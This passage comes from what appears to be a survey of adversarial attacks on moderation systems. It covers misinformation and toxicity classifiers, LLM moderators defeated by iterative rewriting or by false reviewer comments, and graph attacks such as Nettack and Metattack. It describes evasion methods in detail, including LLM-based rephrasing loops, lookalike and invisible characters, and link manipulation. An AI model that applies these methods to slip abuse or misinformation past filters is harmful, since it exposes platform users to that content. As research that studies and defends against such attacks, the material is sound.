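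The best teams far surpassed the earlier attacks. The winner, described in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), combined several attacks so that if one failed, another took over. Its average BODEGA score was 0.75, compared with 0.71 for the runner-up, TextTrojaners, and 0.43 for BERT-Attack. The extra training made RoBERTa harder to attack on propaganda and rumours, but the attackers still found adversarial examples for nearly all texts.

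The organisers then took 100 successful examples from each team's attacks on the RoBERTa fact checker. One participant and one organiser judged whether each example kept the original meaning, and another organiser settled disagreements. The last column of the table multiplies the share of changed decisions by the share of examples that kept their meaning, to estimate roughly how often each method changed the decision without changing the meaning.

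| Team | Main method | Decision changed | BLEURT similarity | Meaning kept, human judges | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU_NLP | Lookalike characters, word swaps | 68% | 0.78 | 96% | 65% |
| TurQUaz | Lookalike characters, split words | 100% | 0.75 | 62% | 62% |
| SINAI | Lookalike characters | 50% | 0.89 | 99% | 50% |
| Palöri | Word swaps | 100% | 0.68 | 14% | 14% |
| OpenFact | Several word-level attacks | 100% | 0.82 | 11% | 11% |
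| TextTrojaners | Word swaps and deletions | 100% | 0.84 | 7% | 7% |

The two teams at the top of the leaderboard preserved meaning worst, and SINAI, which had the lowest BODEGA score, preserved it best. BLEURT scores were higher for OpenFact's texts than for MMU_NLP's, although the judges found that OpenFact had usually changed the meaning and MMU_NLP almost never had. OpenFact often altered dates and places, and TextTrojaners chose replacement words that fitted the surrounding text without considering the original word.

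The organisers picked fact checking because small changes matter so much there, so these figures are probably worse than they would be for news articles. The judges also disagreed fairly often, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.52, but the gap between 99% and 7% is too large for disagreement to explain. Lookalike characters may also make readers distrust a post because the letters are oddly shaped, which the judges did not rate.

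### What a query costs

The leading attacks also needed far more queries. TextTrojaners used an average of 15,458 per rumour thread against RoBERTa; OpenFact did not report its queries. A query takes a fraction of a second of computing in a laboratory, but on a platform it may mean submitting a post and seeing whether it stays up.

Social-media companies do not publish their posting limits, but Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, estimate them at between 10 and 100 submissions a day. At 50 a day, BERT-Attack's 110 queries for a propaganda sentence against GEMMA 7B would take a little over two days. The 2,313 queries for a news article would take 46 days, by which time the news would be out of date. TextTrojaners would need about ten months for a rumour. Submitting dozens of near-identical posts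 that the filter rejects would also give the platform a good reason to suspend the account.

BERT-Attack needs more queries for long texts because it queries the classifier once for every word to rank the words. With a low query limit, it can run out before it has replaced any of them.

An attacker could get around the query limit by using a surrogate model or by learning from earlier attempts. XARELLO, an earlier system by Przybyła and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to learn which changes work against a particular classifier, and then needs far fewer queries for each new text. This approach may stop working if the platform updates its classifier often.

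### Rephrasing with a language model

Przybyła, McGill and Saggion designed an attack called TREPAT for an attacker with only 50 queries per text. It works in four steps:

1. Split the text into sentences, and long sentences into phrases.
2. Ask a language model for five rephrasings of each piece.
3. Compare each rephrasing with the original and break it down into separate changes.
4. Apply these changes to the original one at a time, submitting each new version to the classifier. Keep the five versions that lower its confidence most and build on them. If the changes run out, ask for new rephrasings of the best version so far.

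For example, a language model rephrased "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". TREPAT extracts three changes from this rephrasing: "rise of" becomes "surge in", "is resulting in" becomes "has caused", and "discontent" becomes "unease". It can try each change alone before combining them. Word-by-word attacks cannot make the first two, which replace several words at once. A simpler version of TREPAT skips the third and fourth steps and submits the rephrasings as they are.

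A small language model is enough for the attack. Of six models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, the smallest worked best on rumours and news. The researchers chose OLMo, which has 7 billion, because it is unusually open. Asking for a more informal style worked best on news, propaganda and fact checks, while a more formal style worked best on tweets.

The next table shows the share of texts for which each attack changed BERT's decision in either direction. The column without a limit comes from the original BODEGA tests.

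| Task | Average length in words | BERT-Attack, no limit | BERT-Attack, 50 queries | TREPAT, 50 queries | Simple TREPAT, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 70% | 35% | 39% | 56% |
| Fact checking | 41 | 77% | 31% | 44% | 64% |
| Rumours | 320 | 44% | 5% | 14% | 17% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | 96% | 0% | 19% | 30% |

The query limit cut BERT-Attack's success rate by about half on propaganda and from 96% to zero on news. A modified BERT-Attack that picked words at random, instead of using queries to rank them, had a success rate of 11% on news. TREPAT did better but still failed on most long texts.

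On propaganda, TREPAT and BERT-Attack had equal BODEGA scores against BERT. Simple TREPAT changed more of BERT's decisions but scored lower because it rewrote the sentences so heavily. One of the two TREPAT versions had the best score, or tied for it, in 15 of the 16 combinations of four tasks and four classifiers. BERT-Attack scored highest in the other, propaganda with GEMMA 7B. TREPAT led with limits of 10, 50 and 100 queries, but with 250 the lead went to BeamAttack, the word-replacement method that TextTrojaners had entered in InCrediblAE.

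Two linguists compared 350 of TREPAT's examples with those of the best rival attack. When they had a preference, they judged that TREPAT kept the meaning better in 64% of cases for propaganda and 75% for news. They slightly preferred TREPAT's language overall for how natural it sounded, but preferred its rivals' for fact checks. One of TREPAT's rephrasings contained the phrase "an american 1986 american movie". Because the linguists only compared attacks, their judgements do not show how many of TREPAT's examples would have passed a test of meaning like the one at InCrediblAE. Language models also tended to replace crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms, which can soften the message.

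TREPAT still relies on the classifier's confidence scores, which platforms rarely reveal. Without them, an attacker can't tell when a rejected version came close to succeeding. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) presents an attack that needs only the detector's label and makes few queries. It uses language models to reword false claims, and it succeeded in 46.92% of cases on average against four systems that look up evidence before judging a claim, including two real-world services. Hiding confidence scores and limiting queries therefore make attacks harder but don't rule them out.

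A platform may also pass the text to other systems after classifying it. The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) finds that text-level defences mostly address machine-generated misinformation and attempts to disguise it. Less research connects these defences with what happens when a platform recommends an altered text or another system retrieves it.

### Whether larger models are harder to fool

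Larger models were usually more accurate on BODEGA's tasks, but they could also be easier to fool. In the original BODEGA tests, Przybyła and colleagues reported that attacks on GEMMA were up to 27% more successful than attacks on the smaller BERT.

The 27% is a relative difference between BODEGA scores. When the aim was to get refuted claims past the fact checker, the best attack scored 0.52 against GEMMA 7B and 0.41 against BERT. The share of claims that got through was 80% for GEMMA 7B and 62% for BERT.

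This was the largest such gap for attacks that tried to hide non-credible content. On hyperpartisan news, GEMMA 7B was much harder to fool than BERT: the best attack scores were 0.31 against GEMMA 7B and 0.57 against BERT. Even in fact checking, the result depended on the attack. BERT-Attack produced both scores behind the 27%, but five of the other seven attacks scored lower against GEMMA 7B than against BERT. The biggest drop was for DeepWordBug, which alters individual characters and got 27% of refuted claims past BERT but 3% past GEMMA 7B.

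The two models differed in training method as well as size. Przybyła and colleagues adapted GEMMA with a less compute-intensive method that adjusts a small set of added weights, which may have affected the model's robustness.

In the TREPAT tests, GEMMA 7B was harder to fool than BERT on fact checking, the reverse of the result behind the 27%. With 50 queries, the best attack scored 0.30 against GEMMA 7B and 0.38 against BERT. GEMMA 7B was also harder to fool on news, but slightly easier on propaganda and rumours. The small recurrent network was consistently the easiest target in both sets of tests.

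These tests don't show whether larger models are generally harder to fool, because the models' ranking changes with the task and the attack. GEMMA 7B also dates from 2024 and is small compared with the leading language models of 2026, so its results are weak evidence of how those models would perform as misinformation filters.

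## Toxicity and hate-speech filters

Someone trying to get abuse past a filter can misspell the words, since readers will still understand the insult. The first tests of toxicity filters did little more than this.

### Two early tests

In February 2017, Google and its offshoot Jigsaw launched Perspective, a service that gives a comment a toxicity score from 0% to 100%. Its developers had trained it on comments from publishers, which panels of ten people had rated. Later that month, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, tested it on a public demo page that scored any phrase a visitor typed.

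They took nine abusive phrases that the page offered as examples and misspelled or broke up the abusive words. The average score fell from 85% to 14%, and no altered phrase scored above 20%. When they instead kept the spelling and negated the phrases, the average was still 76%. For example, "It's stupid and wrong" scored 89%, and "It's not stupid and wrong" scored 83%. Perspective's scores evidently depended much more on particular words than on the sentence's meaning.

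An edit that worked in one phrase tended to work in others, so an attacker could reuse a list of altered words. But the test used nine hand-picked phrases, so its results can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Perspective was also fairly robust to some random misspellings.

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, ran a broader test, using six automatic edits against seven hate-speech classifiers rebuilt from four earlier papers. Two edits altered words, two altered the spaces between words, and two added harmless words to the post. All seven classifiers were vulnerable, though to different extents. A combination of two edits defeated every classifier that processed whole words, and it also worked against Perspective. Classifiers that processed short runs of characters were more resistant. Training on altered texts helped only partly.

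One of their side experiments shows why whole-word classifiers were so fragile. One classifier's apparent skill at telling offensive tweets from hateful ones came from gaps in its vocabulary. It labelled 89% of the merely offensive tweets as not hateful, compared with 23% to 40% for the others, but its vocabulary lacked over 40% of the words in an average tweet. It treated all of these as the same unknown word, which it had learned to associate with harmless text. Misspelling a slur can hide it from a whole-word classifier in the same way.

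Even without an attacker, the classifiers' F-scores fell from between 0.70 and 0.86 on data like their training data to 0.51 or lower on other datasets. Perspective had a related problem with swearing. Adding a swear word to "You are great" raised its toxicity score from 3% to 82%.

These results describe systems that have since changed. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) reports that Perspective improved greatly after early criticism. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) tested it after a later update and still found serious shortcomings on a new set of adversarial comments. Many newer classifiers also split unfamiliar words into fragments, so a misspelled word still provides some information.

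### What gradients add

Neither of the early tests used gradients. Someone hiding an insult usually knows which word will trigger the filter, so they don't need to calculate it. At this stage, image research mainly contributed terms for describing the problem.

Calculating what to change helps more when the attacker wants to make few edits or when no single word obviously triggers the filter. DeepWordBug, the character-level attack from the BODEGA tests, uses the classifier's outputs to find the most influential words and then makes simple edits to them, as Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) explain in their survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications*. HotFlip instead uses gradients to choose which character to change.

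Gradient-based attacks can also find weaknesses that a person would probably miss. In an example from *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025), one such attack got the comment "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles" past a classifier by changing "observations" to "terms" and leaving "imbeciles" in place.

### Changes that readers cannot see

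Readers notice misspellings, but text can also change without looking different. Computers store characters as numeric codes. Some codes produce the same shape on screen as others, some display nothing, and some only control the direction of the text.

Boucher and colleagues used such characters to attack text classifiers in *Bad Characters*, and *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) applies their method to fact-checking systems. The changed characters disrupt the step that divides text into vocabulary entries, so the classifier receives unknown words or the wrong fragments. The attacker needs only black-box access. A search program tries different sets of changes, up to a maximum number of changes, to find the set that most reduces the classifier's score for the correct answer. In the fact-checking tests, the selected changes were often in names and main verbs.

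*Fall of Giants* (2021), which studies how invisible characters affect commercial text-analysis services, describes a 2018 phishing campaign that put such characters in malicious links to evade Microsoft's detection.

Such changes are the closest text equivalent of imperceptible noise in an image. Readers see the same post, so its correct label cannot have changed, whereas replacing words may alter the meaning. At the InCrediblAE competition, the two teams whose examples best kept their meaning both used lookalike characters.

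Although character replacements resemble image noise, a single one can give the model an entirely different word vector, whereas changing one pixel barely affects the network. A few replacements may therefore be enough to evade the filter.

A platform can defend against this by normalising each post before classifying it, which means deleting characters that do not display and replacing each lookalike with a standard letter. The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for character codes, publishes a mapping of characters that are meant to look identical and a list of characters that people commonly confuse, according to *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024). If the filter's list covers the characters that an attacker used, the filter can restore the original text exactly, and the classifier then gives the same answer as before the attack.

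No comparable list could exist for images, because any brightness value is valid for a pixel and a defender can't tell from a value of 131 that it used to be 128. Blurring or compressing a picture may remove some of the attacker's changes, but it also removes real detail, and an attacker who knows about the defence can look for changes that survive it.

Normalisation that always deletes invisible characters will damage some ordinary posts, because some of these characters have proper uses, such as controlling how letters join or displaying right-to-left languages. Normalisation also doesn't correct visible misspellings. A spelling checker would catch many of those, but Hosseini and colleagues warned that it might increase false alarms.

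### Silencing an attention head

In a revised version of their paper, Furniturewala and Zubiaga looked for the parts of a classifier that attacks exploit, whereas normalisation does not change the classifier. BERT and RoBERTa each contain 144 attention heads, which are components that update a word's vector using information from other words. The researchers set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured how the classifier's errors changed.

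They trained both models on two datasets: Jigsaw, which contains comments written by people, and ToxiGen, which contains statements about minority groups generated by the language model GPT-3. Their white-box attack ran PGD on the word vectors and then moved to the nearest valid vocabulary entries. It succeeded on 32.6% of the Jigsaw comments against RoBERTa, and on 61% to 69% of texts in the other three combinations of model and dataset. The researchers searched for vulnerable heads using only the successful examples, so accuracy on them was close to zero from the start.

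Silencing a single attention head raised accuracy on the attacked Jigsaw comments by up to 70.4 percentage points for RoBERTa and 50.5 points for BERT. On ToxiGen, the gain was about 23.5 points for either model. When the researchers chose the head using half of the examples, silencing it worked about equally well on the other half.

They then compared silencing two heads with two kinds of retraining: adversarial training, which perturbs the word vectors during training, and data augmentation, which adds attacked texts to the training data. The table shows accuracy on attacked texts, with clean accuracy in brackets.

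| Classifier | No defence | Two heads silenced | Adversarial training | Data augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 0.0% (94.5%) | 73.1% (93.9%) | 69.0% (94.9%) | 59.1% (83.6%) |
| BERT, Jigsaw | 0.0% (94.9%) | 66.0% (94.7%) | 42.7% (95.0%) | 65.8% (88.7%) |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 0.0% (86.2%) | 29.8% (85.5%) | 38.7% (86.9%) | 58.9% (86.5%) |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 0.2% (82.3%) | 29.1% (81.4%) | 35.0% (83.2%) | 45.3% (82.9%) |

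The figures for adversarial training come from the best of ten passes through the training data. On Jigsaw, RoBERTa's accuracy on attacked comments fell from 69.0% after the best pass to 12.4% after the next, and BERT's fell from 42.7% to 10.9%.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the difference between the datasets to how the classifiers distribute computation across attention heads. Toxicity in Jigsaw is more closely tied to particular words, and classifiers trained on it depend heavily on one head. Disabling that head in RoBERTa reduced its accuracy on a balanced set of unaltered comments from 79.9% to 68.3%. It also blocked much of the attack, which exploited the same head. During adversarial training, the perturbations again acted mainly through this head. According to the researchers, the model came to rely on it even more, until its resistance to the attack collapsed.

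ToxiGen's statements are subtler than Jigsaw's, and no single head affected clean accuracy by more than about half a percentage point, so silencing one or two heads helped less. But because the classifiers relied on many heads, they could learn from attacked texts added to their training data without disrupting a pathway that everything else depended on. On Jigsaw, the same augmentation reduced clean accuracy by 6 to 11 points.

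This explanation fits the four classifiers, but the datasets also differ in how much toxic text they contain. Only 7.9% of the Jigsaw comments selected for attack were toxic, compared with about half of the ToxiGen statements. At least three quarters of the attacks that fooled RoBERTa on Jigsaw must therefore have made it label a harmless comment as toxic, whereas a troll wants toxic comments to pass the filter.

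In the researchers' own tests, the effect of silencing two attention heads in RoBERTa depended on the share of Jigsaw comments that were toxic. When 10% were toxic, accuracy on attacked comments rose by 87.1 percentage points and clean accuracy fell by 1.7. When 90% were toxic, the gain was only 9.9 points and the loss was 36.9. The main head helps to detect toxicity, so silencing it mostly corrects errors on harmless comments and can let more abuse through.

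The altered classifiers were also tested on examples made against the original versions. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, would target the heads that remained active. The 70.4-point gain therefore helps show where this classifier was weak, but it does not show that silencing a head would stop people from posting abuse.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also attacked Llama Guard 2, a moderation model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Direct attacks on ToxiGen statements succeeded 80% of the time. Silencing one head raised accuracy on attacked statements from 3.3% to 40.6%, but the researchers did not measure the effect on accuracy for unaltered statements. Examples made against BERT and RoBERTa transferred to Llama Guard 2 only 8% to 15% of the time overall, but 31% to 42% of the time for toxic statements, which an attacker would want to hide.

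### Language models that moderate posts

Platforms have begun to replace BERT-style filters with larger language models, which can check a post against written instructions and explain the decision. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these models moderate posts when someone rewrites a post after each rejection.

They collected 5,002 posts from Chinese social-media, e-commerce and local-service platforms. All of them had slipped past moderation before users reported them. The posts included abuse, pornography, gambling and fraud, spam, and advertising that draws users to other sites. Experts recorded what each post really meant and how its writer had disguised it. Jian and colleagues then divided the posts into 229 groups with similar meanings and disguises, and looked for one rewriting strategy that worked across each group:

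1. A language model rewrites every post in the group according to the current strategy.
2. The moderator passes or blocks each version and gives a reason.
3. The attacking model rates how well the harmful intent survived. A version counts as a success if it passes and scores at least 0.5 out of 1.
4. The attacking model studies the failures and proposes a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if it scores better.

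The procedure resembles PGD in taking repeated steps towards a better attack, but written criticism takes the place of the gradient.

Seven leading language models missed an average of 38.4% of the posts in their original form and 80.3% after 12 rounds of rewriting. Most of the increase came in the early rounds. After all 12 rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed about 73%, and GLM 5.1 missed 88.8%. The models missed abuse least often, at 62.5% on average and 46.8% for GPT-5.5, while they missed 91.7% of pornographic posts.

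Smaller models did worse, with an average attack success rate of 91.2%. Training three of them on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform made little difference. When Jian and colleagues took rewrites that had succeeded against GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro and submitted them unchanged to another of these three moderators, between 49% and 55% succeeded again.

The results depend a good deal on which model does the rewriting. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached 73.0%, while Qwen3-32B reached 39.9%. GPT-5.5 reached only 12.3%, mainly because it refused to write the posts or made them harmless.

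Jian and colleagues call their success rates a conservative lower bound because people still recognised harm in many rewrites that the automatic rating had rejected. But people also found that about 16% of the rewrites counted as successes were no longer harmful. Removing that share would reduce the 80.3% success rate to about 67%. The overlooked successes could make up the difference only if the moderators had passed nearly all the remaining rewrites.

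Real attackers would also have a harder time, since platforms seldom explain why they blocked a post. Running 12 rounds on a typical group of about 22 posts takes more than 260 submissions, although several accounts could share them. The benchmark also has no harmless posts, so a moderator could score well by blocking everything. Still, the jump from 38.4% to 80.3% shows that testing moderators on a fixed set of disguised posts greatly underestimates what a persistent attacker can do.

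### Changing the verdict without changing the post

Hosseini and colleagues noticed in 2017 that visitors to Perspective's website could send feedback on its scores. They warned that false reports could poison the model if the developers trained on that feedback. A language model that uses reviewers' feedback to make decisions can be attacked more quickly, because false feedback can change its decision without retraining.

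*Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two collections of posts. A model first judged whether a text was hateful or normal. It then received a comment from a fictitious human reviewer who disagreed, and judged the same text again. The reviewer either defended a hateful text as harmless ("whitewashing") or accused a normal text of hidden hatred ("smearing").

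Some comments only contradicted the model. Others gave a misleading reason, proposed a distorted rule for what counts as hateful, or did both. The table shows accuracy before and after comments that did both, measured on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a collection of social-media posts about stereotypes and bias.

| Model | All texts | Hateful texts | Normal texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9% → 63.4% | 77.7% → 56.1% | 90.1% → 70.6% |
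| Gemini-2.5 | 84.8% → 51.6% | 89.3% → 64.2% | 80.2% → 38.9% |
| Claude-4.5 | 85.6% → 37.6% | 82.5% → 34.1% | 88.7% → 41.2% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78.3% → 45.1% | 65.0% → 59.8% | 91.5% → 30.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9% → 22.3% | 85.2% → 38.1% | 66.6% → 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.0% → 4.2% | 75.1% → 0.8% | 70.9% → 7.5% |

Gemini-2.5's accuracy fell even further, to 43.7%, when the comment gave only the distorted rule. Accuracy before the attack did not reliably predict resistance, as the first three models started within two points of each other. Several models ended far below the 50% expected from guessing on equal numbers of hateful and normal texts. These models followed the reviewer, including on many texts they had just judged correctly.

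Most of the models were much more vulnerable to smearing than to whitewashing, but Llama-3.1-8B was more vulnerable to whitewashing. Vulnerability to smearing matters because it gives attackers a way to silence other people. Neutrally asking a model to reconsider did not restore its accuracy, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell further.

The image classifiers described earlier don't have an equivalent weakness, because they take a picture, return a label and accept no comments disputing it. This attack leaves the post unchanged, so no perturbation budget limits it and normalising the post cannot stop it. However, the attacker needs access to the channel for reviewers' comments, for example through a dishonest reviewer or a stolen account.

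Ignoring reviewers altogether would lose the benefit of correct comments. When the comments supported the correct answer, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the same collection rose from 75.9% to 97.3%. After an attack, telling the model to set the reviewer's opinion aside raised accuracy only from 22.3% to 44.3%. Adding a second reviewer who gave the correct answer raised accuracy to 53.7%, but mostly by making the model call almost everything hateful. The model then correctly labelled 99.8% of the hateful texts but only 7.6% of the normal ones.

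Fine-tuning worked much better. After Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on similar exchanges, its accuracy was 87.6% without an attack and 84.6% with the combined false reason and rule. Llama-3.1-8B reached 86.2% under the same attack, up from about 4%. These tests covered only false feedback, so they don't show whether the fine-tuned models had learned to tell good advice from bad or to ignore all reviewers.

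## Adding and removing links in a network

The attacks on filters changed a post or the comments around it. If a platform also uses the connections between accounts, attackers can change those too, because anyone with an account can follow, befriend or drop other accounts.

As with words, the attacker can make only whole changes, and there are many to choose from. Researchers often test attacks on Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 scientific papers joined by 7,981 citations. Each of its nearly 4 million pairs of papers offers a possible change, because the attacker can add a link where there is none or delete an existing one.

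Adding or removing one link can affect many predictions. In a two-layer graph neural network, a new link between two accounts with 20 neighbours each can alter the predictions for both accounts and all 40 neighbours. An attacker can therefore change an account's predicted label without altering the account itself, for example by hijacking some of its neighbours. An image classifier handles each picture separately, so altering one picture does not change the prediction for another.

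Poisoning is a natural threat in transductive learning, the standard setting, where only some nodes have labels and the model trains on the whole network to predict the rest. Anyone with an account can add links to a social network, whereas someone who wants to poison an image classifier has to get pictures into a collection that somebody else assembles.

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) pointed out in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* that predictions based on many nodes at once might also be harder for an attacker to change.

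### Outvoting the neighbours

Suppose a model scores an account by averaging the scores of its d neighbours, each of which scores 0.9 for "fake", and labels the account fake if the average is at least 0.5. The account's owner adds links to k accounts that score 0.1. The label changes when

(0.9·d + 0.1·k) / (d + k) < 0.5

which is true exactly when k is greater than d. An account with 2 neighbours needs three new links, which bring its average down to 0.42. For an account with 50 neighbours, three new links only reduce the average to 0.85, and it takes 51 to change the label. Deleting links to fake neighbours helps, but each deletion saves just one addition, so the total number of changes must still exceed d. If the model also counts the account's own score of 0.9, the owner needs one more link.

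Well-connected accounts are therefore harder to flip, but the difficulty also depends on which accounts the new links lead to. The graph convolutional network (GCN), the usual target in these studies, divides each neighbour's contribution by the square root of the product of the two nodes' link counts, so a new neighbour with few links counts for more than a popular one. Consistent with this, *DeepInsight* (2021), a study of how to detect such attacks, reports that Nettack, the attack that Zügner and colleagues designed, tends to link its target to nodes with few links.

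### Nettack

Nettack changes the label of one chosen node, the target. The attacker knows the network but not the classifier, and works with a surrogate:

1. Train the surrogate on the unchanged network. It is a two-layer GCN without the non-linear function between layers.
2. Choose the attacker nodes, whose links and features may change. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. In an influencer attack, the attacker nodes are other nodes, such as the target's neighbours.
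3. List every single change that involves an attacker node and passes two tests of whether anyone would notice it.
4. For each change, compute how far the surrogate's score for the best wrong class would exceed its score for the original class.
5. Make the change with the highest result, and repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out.
6. Train the real classifier on the changed network and see how it labels the target.

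The surrogate's scores are

Â² X W

where X holds the nodes' features and W the learned weights. Â is a table with a row and a column for every node, and it records which nodes have links, scaled by their link counts. The square comes from the two layers. HotFlip estimated the effect of swapping a word from a slope, but Nettack calculates the surrogate's new score exactly. It can afford to do so because the score depends only on nodes within two links of the target, and a formula updates the affected entries of Â² without recomputing the rest. Zügner and colleagues found that gradients often estimated the effect of flipping a link badly, and sometimes even got its direction wrong.

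Deciding what counts as unnoticeable is harder than for images. Nobody can check a large network by eye, so Zügner and colleagues chose to preserve its degree distribution, which records how many nodes have one link, two links and so on. In many real networks this roughly follows a power law, with the share of nodes that have x links proportional to x^(−α). Nettack fits α three times: to the original network, to the changed one, and to both pooled together. It then compares how well the fits explain the data:

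Λ = 2 · (l_original + l_changed − l_pooled)

Each l is the logarithm of the likelihood under that fit. If one power law describes both networks as well as two separate ones do, Λ is close to zero. Statisticians usually conclude that two samples differ when Λ is above about 3.84. Nettack rejects any change that takes Λ to 0.004 or more, a limit that 95% of pairs of samples from the same power law would fail.

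The second test covers features, which in Cora-ML are the words in a paper's abstract. Nettack adds a word only if it has often appeared alongside the words already in the abstract. Without this test, the attack inserted "david" into papers on neural networks.

The degree test limits changes to the network's overall degree distribution but can miss a large change to one node. An account that goes from 3 links to 8 barely affects a distribution over thousands of accounts. *Structack* (2021) adds a test of the clustering coefficient, which measures how many of a node's neighbours are linked to each other. Adding a link between strangers tends to lower it. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) proposes measuring degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others with a similar number of links.

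### Results on political blogs

PolBlogs is the closest to social media of the networks that Zügner and colleagues attacked. It consists of 1,222 American political blogs with 16,714 links between them. The classifier sorts the blogs into two political camps using only the links, because the blogs have no other features. The attack could add or remove up to d + 2 links per target, where d is the target's number of links, so the limit was 29 for a blog with the average of 27.

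The table shows the share of targets that each classifier still labelled correctly after training on the changed network. Column Networks are another kind of GNN. The influencer attack could change only five randomly chosen neighbours of the target.

| Attack | PolBlogs, GCN | PolBlogs, Column Network | Cora-ML, GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| Nettack, direct | 6% | 47% | 1% |
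| FGSM, adapted to links | 41% | 55% | 3% |
| Random links to the other class | 36% | 56% | 61% |
| Nettack, influencer | 86% | 62% | 67% |

Nettack was clearly the strongest attack. But on PolBlogs, linking a blog to randomly chosen blogs from the other camp reduced the GCN's accuracy from 93% to 36%, more than FGSM did. In the averaging example, a budget of d + 2 is just enough to outweigh the neighbours, even when the model counts the account's own score. Much of the damage on PolBlogs may therefore be due more to the large budget than to which links were chosen. The choice of links mattered far more on Cora-ML.

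Attacking a node through five of its neighbours barely affected the GCN on PolBlogs, where a blog typically has many other neighbours that outweigh those five. The attack worked better on Cora-ML, where papers have fewer than six links on average.

Zügner and colleagues also grouped targets by their number of links. Nettack reduced accuracy from 88% to 0.3% for nodes with one to five links, and from 100% to 5% for nodes with at least 100. Well-connected nodes were only slightly harder to flip because the attacker could make more changes when the target had more links, such as 102 changes for a node with 100 links.

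An attacker does not need to see the whole network. On Cora-ML, direct attacks still did significant damage when the attacker saw only the nearest 10% of the nodes, but influencer attacks needed about 75%.

### Learning an attack from labels alone

*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents RL-S2V, a method for an attacker who sees only the classifier's labels. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. The program adds or removes links one at a time until it has used its budget, then receives a reward of 1 if the classifier mislabels the target and −1 if it does not. Over many attempts, it learns to predict the final reward that each possible change will lead to.

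Even a small network has too many pairs of nodes to score at every step, so RL-S2V picks one end of the link and then the other. In a version of the Cora network with 2,708 papers, it scores about 5,400 nodes instead of more than 7 million ordered pairs. A GNN scores the nodes, so what RL-S2V learns on some targets can carry over to others.

Dai and colleagues wanted to avoid changes that would look suspicious or alter the correct label. They noted that adding or deleting many friends in a short time looks odd in a friendship network, as does befriending someone with whom one shares no friends. In their tests on individual nodes, they allowed the attacker to delete a single link within two steps of the target. The table shows a GCN's accuracy on Cora and on Finance, a network of 2.4 million buyers, sellers and credit cards in which the task is to detect abnormal transactions.

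| Attack, one link deleted | Cora | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 88.7% |
| Random choice | 78.5% | 87.4% |
| Gradient, white-box | 71.3% | 86.3% |
| RL-S2V, labels only | 71.2% | 85.4% |
| Best possible choice | 70.7% | 85.2% |

With labels alone, RL-S2V did about as well as a white-box attack and came close to the best possible result. However, Dai and colleagues found that best result by trying every permitted deletion, which is feasible when the budget is one link, so the test doesn't show that an attacker needs reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning is clearer on new targets that the attacker isn't allowed to query. On such targets in Finance, RL-S2V reduced accuracy from 91.9% to 89.1%, while the best possible choice would have reduced it to 88.9%.

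Dai and colleagues also ran a test in which a simple program could determine the correct label exactly. The classifier had to say whether a random graph consisted of one, two or three separate pieces. They allowed only changes that kept the number of pieces the same, so any errors were the classifier's and not the result of a changed label. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, RL-S2V reduced the accuracy of one well-performing classifier from 97.9% to 49.5%. Nobody has an equivalent way to check whether an account is fake.

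The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) describes two later attacks that built on this approach. ReWatt outperformed RL-S2V. The other attack creates new accounts instead of altering existing links, which its developers considered more realistic.

### Metattack: taking the gradient through training

Nettack treats the surrogate's weights as fixed when choosing changes, although the real model then trains on the changed network. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced Metattack, which accounts for this training and also aims to reduce accuracy across the whole network rather than for one target.

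Training changes the weights θ in small steps that depend on the network A:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α · ∇θ L_train(θₜ, A)

After T steps, a link can affect the model's error in two ways. It is part of the network that the finished model reads, and it has influenced every step that led to the final weights. The meta-gradient counts both:

∂L/∂A + (∂L/∂θ_T) · (dθ_T/dA)

To compute the second part, Metattack works back through all the training steps, 100 in the experiments. It then proceeds as follows:

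1. Train a surrogate and use its predictions as stand-ins for the labels that the attacker does not know.
2. Train the surrogate again from a random start and compute the meta-gradient for every pair of nodes.
3. Reverse the sign for pairs that already have a link, since the attacker can only delete those.
4. Flip the pair with the highest score, provided that it passes Nettack's degree test and leaves no node without links.
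5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

The next table shows the share of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified after an attacker changed 5% of the links. CiteSeer is another citation network. The random attack used all the true labels to delete links within classes and add links between classes.

| Attack | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
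| Random, using true labels | 18.0% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| Gradient that ignores training | 17.2% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
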